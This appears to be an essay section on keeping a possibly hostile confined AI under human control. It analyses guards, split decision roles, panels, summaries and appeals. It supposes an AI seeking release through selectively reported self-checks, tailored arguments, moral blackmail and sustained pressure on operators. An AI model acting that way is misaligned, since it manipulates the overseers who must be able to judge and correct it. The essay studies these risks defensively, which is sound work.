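After hearing the AI's demand, the guard in the earlier example thinks the AI is 50% likely to be hostile. As before, a hostile AI with a connection has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a benign one adds no risk, and a cure for all cancers justifies release only if the added risk is below 0.37%.

The AI runs ten checks on its own conduct. A benign AI has a 90% chance of passing each check, and a hostile one has a 50% chance. Either kind shows the guard only the checks it has passed, and tonight the AI shows him six.

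A trusting guard reasons that each pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from a benign AI as from a hostile one. Six passes make the odds 1.8⁶, or 34 to 1, that the AI is benign. He puts the chance of hostility at 2.9% and the added risk at 0.29%, so he opens the connection.

A careful guard has seen the same six passes, but she knows that there were ten checks and infers that the AI failed the other four. Each failure is five times as likely from a hostile AI as from a benign one, so the odds that this AI is benign are 34 ÷ 5⁴, or about 0.054 to 1. She puts the chance of hostility at 95% and the added risk at 9.5%, and she refuses the offer.

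We can also work out how each guard would do on average over many AIs, half of them hostile. The trusting guard releases any AI that shows him at least six passes, and the careful guard requires nine.

| Guard | Hostile AIs released | Benign AIs released | Average net lives saved per AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the checks and always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Trusts the passes | 38% | 99.8% | −134 million |
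| Allows for the missing failures | 1.1% | 74% | +7 million |

The careful guard gains by looking at the checks, as Good's theorem implies, but the trusting guard would do far better to ignore them. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to people who reason correctly about how the evidence reached them. But a guard can't easily tell which of the two he is. He may not even know how many checks there were. If the AI could keep running checks until it had six passes to show, those six passes would give him no information.

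Experts also make the trusting guard's mistake when they can't see what is missing. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the American regulator's complete records. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have positive results, but according to the regulator's analysis of all 74 trials, only 51% did. Researchers now have to register many trials before they start, so that others will notice if the results never appear. A project could likewise accept the AI's checks only if its own staff had listed them beforehand and recorded every result.

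### Arguments one cannot answer

An argument is harder to check than a list of test results. The guard may find no error in any step of the AI's case for release and still want to refuse. This seems unreasonable, because people are supposed to either rebut an argument or accept its conclusion.

However, we don't always follow that principle. Many people who see a "proof" that 1 equals 2 can't find the step that divides by zero, but they are right not to believe it. The guard's case is less clear, since he doesn't know that the AI's conclusion is false. But he can ask how likely he would be to hear such an argument if it were. Suppose the AI is so much more capable than he is that it could produce a case he couldn't fault 95% of the time if it were benign, and 90% of the time if it were hostile. Hearing one should then lower his estimate that it is hostile only from 50% to about 49%.

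Yudkowsky gave a related defence of rules in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He observed that people who seize power for the common good tend to end up serving themselves, though they may have evolved to be sincere about their intentions beforehand. He concluded that someone who cares only about consequences, but knows his brain is unreliable in this way, should follow some prohibitions even when breaking them seems best. If a philosopher says that murdering one person will certainly save five, Yudkowsky replies that humans can't be that certain.

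Yudkowsky's argument fits the guards imperfectly, because he was worried about people's desire for power, and a guard who opens the connection out of pity gains none. An unreliable brain could also lead a guard to refuse out of laziness or fear of blame. The guard's better reason for distrusting his judgement is that an AI with an interest in the outcome has been trying to influence it.

#### The dogmatism paradox

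A guard could easily take this reasoning too far. Saul Kripke raised the problem in a lecture, and Gilbert Harman published it in *Thought* (1973). If I know that something is true, then I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I ought to disregard misleading evidence. So once I know anything, I may apparently ignore all future evidence against it. A guard who knew that release was dangerous could then dismiss every future argument for it without listening.

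Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I may know that the last train leaves at eleven, and be entitled to infer that any timetable that lists a different time is wrong. But if I then see such a timetable on the platform, I no longer know when the train leaves, so I have lost my reason for ignoring the timetable.

The guards disregard the AI's own arguments because of their source, and need not claim that any of them is wrong. The policy would be dogmatic if it dismissed evidence because of the conclusion it supported, but under the provisions described above, people who receive an outside laboratory's evidence that the AI is harmless must take it seriously, however sure they were before.

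#### A plea that is true

Still, a guard who follows such a policy must refuse true pleas as well as false ones. The AI may be benign and its argument sound, in which case patients will die because the guard was not allowed to believe it. In the example of the ten checks, 500 of every 1,000 AIs are benign. Careful guards would free 368 of them, while guards who always refuse free none. If those 368 AIs are persons, they are innocent prisoners who remain confined because nobody trusted the guards to tell them from the dangerous ones.

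No rule of this kind avoids the loss entirely, and when the AI has told the truth, it would be dishonest to blame the AI for that loss. But the policy can limit what the guard must ignore. He is not allowed to open the connection because of what the AI tells him, but he can act on it in other ways. If the AI warns that a hospital is giving children the wrong dose, he can ask a pharmacist to check. If it says that it is harmless and that its keepers have wronged it, he can record its exact words and send them to the people who will next review the rule. Police treat anonymous tips in much the same way, since they can investigate a tip but can't convict anyone on it alone.

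## Separating guards from the decision

In most of the cases so far, one guard hears the AI's plea, thinks about the patients, estimates the danger and decides. A project could divide this work so that the people who talk to the AI don't review the record of its plea or decide on it. It could give the person at the terminal no power to grant anything, show the decision-maker only a summary of the offer, or require several people to agree before anyone opens a connection.

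### Talking without the power to grant

Suppose an operator reads the AI's offer at a terminal, but only his manager can approve a connection, and the equipment is in a building the operator can't enter. When the AI tells him that patients will die if he refuses, he can truthfully reply that he is unable to meet its demand, so moral blackmail can't work on him directly.

The AI can still ask a guard who no longer decides on its release to speak to his manager. He is free to do so, and perhaps he ought to if he thinks the AI is right. He still has a duty to report the offer fairly. He also remains a guard in practice if he could help release the AI in some other way, such as by carrying a phone to the terminal, so the project has to take away the means as well as the authority.

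Police forces have worked like this for decades. A negotiator talks to the hostage-taker, while a commander decides what to concede and whether to attack. In the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1981), the psychologist Wayne Fuselier advised negotiators never to give a flat no, but to promise to try to persuade "my boss" and later apologise for having failed. The hostage-taker then has less reason to be angry with the person he is talking to, and the delay gives him time to calm down. Fuselier looked for negotiators who were willing to accept "responsibility with no authority".

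Negotiators still come under pressure. Sachs (1996) argues that they have to be both close to a suspect and coercive towards him, which usually gives them mixed feelings about him. Fuselier warned that officers may lose their objectivity as the hours pass. He wanted a psychologist to stay out of the conversation and assess the negotiator's state of mind as well as the hostage-taker's. In an account published by the College of Policing, a British officer describes his first deployment, to a woman on a ledge. He stepped in whenever she moved to jump, so that the colleague talking to her could manage his own emotions, and after seven hours two fresh negotiators replaced them. A project could copy these practices by giving each operator short shifts and a colleague who watches him and never talks to the AI.

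Some of the pressure also passes up to the person in charge. In *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure*, Hugh McGowan of the New York police recalls that he thought a chief negotiator could pick his cases, but learned that the job was really to "negotiate with the chief". An AI that can't reach the manager can spend months pressuring the operator, and the manager will probably trust the operator more than he would trust the AI.

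Commanders who are far from the conversation can also misjudge it. *Negotiation Concepts for Commanders* describes a course that the FBI developed because senior officers who didn't understand negotiation might make decisions that hindered it. During the siege near Waco in 1993, the FBI's commanders cut off the electricity on a day when two people had come out, and negotiators complained that such moves punished cooperation. A manager who had never talked to the AI could make the same mistake, for example by taking away a privilege just after the AI had handed over a treatment without getting anything in return.

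### Deciding from a summary

The manager might see only a single page with the terms of the offer and two figures: the treatment would save about 3 million people, and release would add an estimated 1% to the risk of extinction. He wouldn't see the AI's arguments, which it may have tailored to his character, or its story about a particular dying child.

This removes the pressure that comes from wording, timing and familiarity. The manager can read the page on Monday and answer on Thursday. But the page still mentions the 3 million patients, and if the risk were really one in a million, those two figures would be a strong reason to comply, even in a dry summary.

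Much then depends on who writes the summary, because an operator who has come to trust the AI may make its case without meaning to. A fixed form would help, especially if someone who has never talked to the AI fills in the estimate of the danger. Police negotiators write similar papers for their commanders. *Negotiation Position Papers* (Dalfonzo and Romano, 2003) recommends them for setting out a position clearly, but says they should supplement spoken briefings. A manager likewise has to be able to ask questions, and each answer will pass on a little more of the AI's plea.

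A summary may also correct an imbalance. The AI can describe a real child who will die without the treatment, but nobody knows which people its release would kill. A summary presents both groups only as numbers. How much this matters depends on whether people choose differently when they think about an individual.

#### One patient or many

Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky tested this in *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups* (1990). They gave doctors short case histories about either one patient or a group of similar patients. In one, a student was tired, slept badly and couldn't concentrate, and the doctor could add a $20 blood test for a rare but treatable condition. Of the doctors who read about one student, 30% recommended the test, compared with 17% of those who read about a group. Redelmeier and Tversky concluded that doctors give more weight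 to a patient's personal concerns when they consider her alone, and more weight to general effectiveness when they consider a group.

In another of their cases, students were more willing to recommend a risky but worthwhile treatment for one woman than for many. Michael DeKay and colleagues repeated that case in 2000 with enough participants to detect the difference, but didn't find it. In 1994 Hux, Levinton and Naylor had found that doctors were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline for all. The original result may therefore hold only for some choices, such as whether to spend a little more on reassurance. It didn't appear in the choices about risky treatments, which are closer to the guards' choice.

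#### Rokia and the millions

Psychologists have also studied whether people give more to an identified victim than to victims described only by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others gave figures about hunger among millions of Africans.

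In the first experiment, with 121 people, half the participants read only the letter. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17. The other half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their average gift to Rokia was much lower, at $1.36, but their average gift to the millions was hardly higher, at $1.26.

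Two of the later experiments had similar results. In one, with 159 people, those who read only Rokia's story gave an average of $2.38, while those who read the same story with the figures added gave $1.43. In the other, 165 people first did arithmetic or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but the exercise made no difference to gifts for the millions. If managers reacted the same way, a page of figures would make them care less about the child in the AI's story without making them care more about anyone else.

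However, the effect now looks very weak. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. This means a donor who had seen an identified victim would be more generous than one who hadn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They found the effect reliable mainly in certain cases, such as appeals for money with a photograph of a poor child.

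Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed those results in 2023 and found signs that journals had favoured positive ones. After allowing for this, they put the average correlation at 0.002, practically zero. They also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists this as a failure to replicate. Other researchers repeated another well-known experiment on identified victims, with 1,835 participants, and also found no effect. There may still be a related tendency to help larger groups less, since *Helping one or helping many?*, which combines 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that the size of a group of victims had a negative effect.

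The participants in these experiments read imaginary case histories or decided what to do with $5. None of them was guarding an AI, and nobody had spent months learning how to persuade them. The results give little reason to think that hiding a child's photograph from the manager would change his decision. The better reason to give him a summary is to keep him out of a long conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade him.

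### Requiring several people to agree

If any one of three people can release the AI, it has to persuade only the most persuadable of them, but if all three must agree, it also has to persuade the most stubborn. Suppose each person, deciding independently, would approve a wrong release 5% of the time and a right one 80% of the time.

| Who must approve | Chance of approving a wrong release | Chance of approving a right release |
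|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 80% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 90% |
| All three | 0.01% | 51% |

A panel that requires two of its three members to approve a release makes fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than one person would. Requiring all three to agree protects much better against wrongful approvals, but the panel would refuse nearly half of the releases it should approve, and patients would die each time.

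People who hear the same argument don't make independent mistakes, though. If there is a 1% chance that the AI has found an argument that would persuade anybody, the chance of a wrong unanimous release is at least 1%, about 80 times the figure in the table. The members would do better if they had different training and each formed a first opinion separately.

No member of such a panel can release the AI alone, so none has to feel that the patients' lives depend on her. But if two have agreed to the release and the third knows it, she is back in the position of the lone guard. Conversely, a member who is sure that a colleague will refuse can vote for release and feel merciful, believing there is no risk. If all three reason this way, they will release the AI. Secret, simultaneous votes would solve the first problem, but the second requires each member to vote as if hers were the only vote.

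Time for discussion may also help. *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* quotes an interview with a clinician who recalled that when a group planning for shortages disagreed, its chair asked everyone to take some time to think. The clinician added that their own opinion had probably changed since the previous interview.

If release requires a unanimous vote, the AI stays confined whenever the panel is divided or unavailable. That is sensible for release, but the project shouldn't apply the same rule to cures and discoveries the AI offers without asking for anything in return. If it did, one nervous member could keep a working drug from patients without making the AI's confinement more secure.

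### Who decides about ventilators

In 2020, hospitals planned to use all these separations at once, because they feared that Covid-19 patients would outnumber ventilators. Truog, Mitchell and Daley (2020), in *The Toughest Triage*, calculated that the United States might have between 1.4 and 31 patients per ventilator. Someone who depends entirely on a ventilator usually dies within minutes of losing it. New York's guidelines already left the choice to an officer or committee with no part in the patient's care, and Truog and colleagues recommended that respected clinicians volunteer for such committees.

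The doctor at the bedside could then keep acting for her own patient and appeal if the committee decided against him. The committee would also speak to the family, because a doctor trying to comfort them might pretend that a ventilator would have been useless. Another team would switch off the ventilator. Truog and colleagues had read reports of Italian doctors weeping in hospital corridors over such choices, and feared that some clinicians would suffer disabling distress.

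Many American states planned something similar. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that 15 of 26 sets of guidelines recommended committees independent of patient care. One aim was to reduce moral distress, the anguish people feel when they have to act against their own moral judgement. A South African proposal, *Prioritising ‘already-scarce’ intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, adds that committees could share the legal responsibility, so doctors would fear prosecution less.

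But the people on the committees may suffer too. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied 41 people who had practised making these choices in Washington State. The teams worked from a short form with details such as the patient's age, serious illnesses and reasons for needing intensive care, and some members thought it irresponsible to decide on so little information. The University of Washington's *Clinicians grapple with decisions in crisis-care simulation* reports that they felt moral distress even though this was only an exercise. So the arrangement may move the distress from one group to another, which can still be worthwhile because the committee's members are volunteers and don't have to go back to the bedside afterwards.

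In Israel, by contrast, hospital committees can only advise. According to the *Israeli Position Paper*, each committee has a senior specialist, a nurse, an ethicist and a member of the clergy, but a senior intensive-care specialist decides after consulting another specialist. For a confined AI, this would mean leaving the decision with one experienced guard and giving him colleagues to consult. He would hear the whole plea and could discuss his doubts with them, but the AI would still need to persuade only one person.

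Guards are more like negotiators than triage doctors in that someone is trying to manipulate them. A triage committee that denies someone a ventilator can take comfort that another patient will use it and may recover, while guards who refuse a cure can never point to anyone they saved.

### Obedience, distance and divided responsibility

The case against distance begins with evidence that people find it easier to harm those they can't see. In the experiments Stanley Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), an experimenter told participants to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied how close participants were to the man, with 40 participants in each version.

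| Where the victim was | Participants who went on to the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 25 of 40 |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Close enough that the participant had to force his hand on to a metal plate | 12 of 40 |

In another version, someone else pressed the switch while the participant did a minor task, and 37 of 40 carried on to the end. An operator who only passes on the AI's words, or a manager who only signs a form, plays a similarly small part in what happens to the patients.

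Many of Milgram's participants later said they had doubted whether the shocks were real, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. They were also inflicting harm, whereas guards who refuse a cure are usually letting people die. But the pattern is worrying, because if it holds for guards, a manager who never meets a cancer patient will find it easier to refuse, whether or not refusing is right.

Other versions of the experiment give some support for keeping the manager away from the AI. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. People found it easier to resist him when he was further away. In another version, two other people, secretly working for Milgram, refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued. A panel can help its members resist pressure in the same way, as long as one of them is willing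 to object first.

Albert Bandura gave a fuller account of how conscience fails in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). He thought most people hold themselves to moral standards but can stop applying them without giving them up. One way is to shift responsibility onto whoever gave the order. Another is to divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so that people focus on doing their own part well. Group decisions have a similar effect, because a member can always blame the harm mostly on the others.

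Bandura had tested the last idea with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in 1975. Participants chose the strength of shocks for people who had supposedly made bad decisions. They chose stronger shocks when they believed the strength would be averaged from several people's choices than when each was solely responsible.

A project that used every separation would give everyone in it an excuse for a refusal. The operator could say he had no authority, the manager could say he relied on the summary, and each panel member could say the others had voted the same way. Three million people might die without anyone in the project feeling that he had refused them the treatment. The project's members might also not feel the regret that can be appropriate even after a correct refusal, and so have less motive to look for the treatment elsewhere.

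### Hearing a plea that is just

The other objection is that keeping the manager away from the AI, like a rule against acting on its arguments, blocks just pleas as well as manipulative ones. The AI may be a person whom the project has no right to confine, or it may have noticed a mistake in the estimate of the danger. A manager who sees only a page of figures will never learn of either.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a complaint that the Secretary of Agriculture had set stockyard agents' prices without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Other officials could collect and sift the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it himself. To meet that standard, a manager would have to read more than the number of lives at stake and the level of risk, though an accurate summary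 of the AI's case might be enough.

People who decide at a distance can also act on prejudices that meeting the people affected might have corrected. In the 1960s, a hospital committee in Seattle chose which patients would get the few places for kidney dialysis. Its members worked from files and considered factors such as income and churchgoing. *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* reports that people called it the "God committee" and criticised it fiercely. In 1972 Congress made the treatment available to nearly everyone who needed it, which removed the need to choose.

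#### An advocate for the patients

A project could appoint someone to the deciding body to speak for the patients. Around 1990, after years of protesting that researchers were ignoring the people who were dying, American AIDS activists won similar places on the committees that planned trials of AIDS drugs.

The advocate must believe the case she argues. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared real dissenters with people playing devil's advocate, and found that groups thought of more and better solutions when the dissent was genuine. A patients' association should therefore choose the advocate, rather than the project assigning the role to a member of staff. She could also take the other members to a cancer ward once a year, so that they meet patients the AI didn't select, at a time when they have no offer from it to decide on.

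An advocate for the patients seems to me a good answer to the worry about callousness, because she brings the decision-makers closer to the patients without bringing them closer to the AI. But she doesn't speak for the AI. She may badly want the treatment the AI offers and not care at all whether its confinement is just. If there is a serious chance that the AI is a person, it needs its own representative.

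That representative would have to read the whole plea, so the AI could manipulate her. The project could limit the damage by giving her no vote and having her put the case in her own words. Her retelling would remove most of the flattery, threats and clever timing, but should preserve a sound argument. It would also preserve an unsound argument that no human can fault, so the deciding body would need evidence from outside the conversation before acting on either.

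#### Published reasons

The other reply is to publish the reasons for every refusal. The deciding body would describe the offer and the danger, and state how many people it expected to die and what evidence would change its mind, as a single guard would when accounting for his refusal. Each member would sign the statement. Hospitals that ration treatment do something like this on a smaller scale. The guide *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources during COVID-19 pandemic* recommends that at least two senior staff set a patient's priority, and that the hospital tell the patient or his representative and record the process in his notes.

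Signed reasons make it harder for members to hide in a group, which addresses much of Bandura's concern. They may also improve the decision if members know beforehand that they will have to explain it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a choice to an audience whose views they don't know, but tend to say what the audience wants to hear when they do know its views. Families of cancer patients would be vocal and their views well known, so publication could give the AI another way to put pressure on the guards. A short delay before publishing would help, as would giving the reasons to people who fear the AI's release as well as to those who want its cure.

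Some reasons would have to stay secret, such as a weakness in the confinement that the AI might exploit, and someone independent should read those in full. Even complete publication only lets outsiders check the reasons the deciding body gave. If the AI's best argument never reached that body, the published reasons won't include it, and outsiders won't know it is missing.

The best remedy for that is an appeal, like the one Truog and colleagues proposed when they let the bedside doctor challenge the committee. An operator who thinks the summary left out something important should be able to take the full record to a second group. That group would read it slowly, away from the terminal, and could order an investigation but not a release. A just plea would then have a real chance of being heard. It would still fail if the AI had only its own word to offer, and whether that is acceptable depends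 on how dangerous a mistake would be. It is acceptable if a mistake carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. But if the worst the AI could do was embarrass the company that built it, the guards would have no excuse for keeping its plea from the people who could free it.
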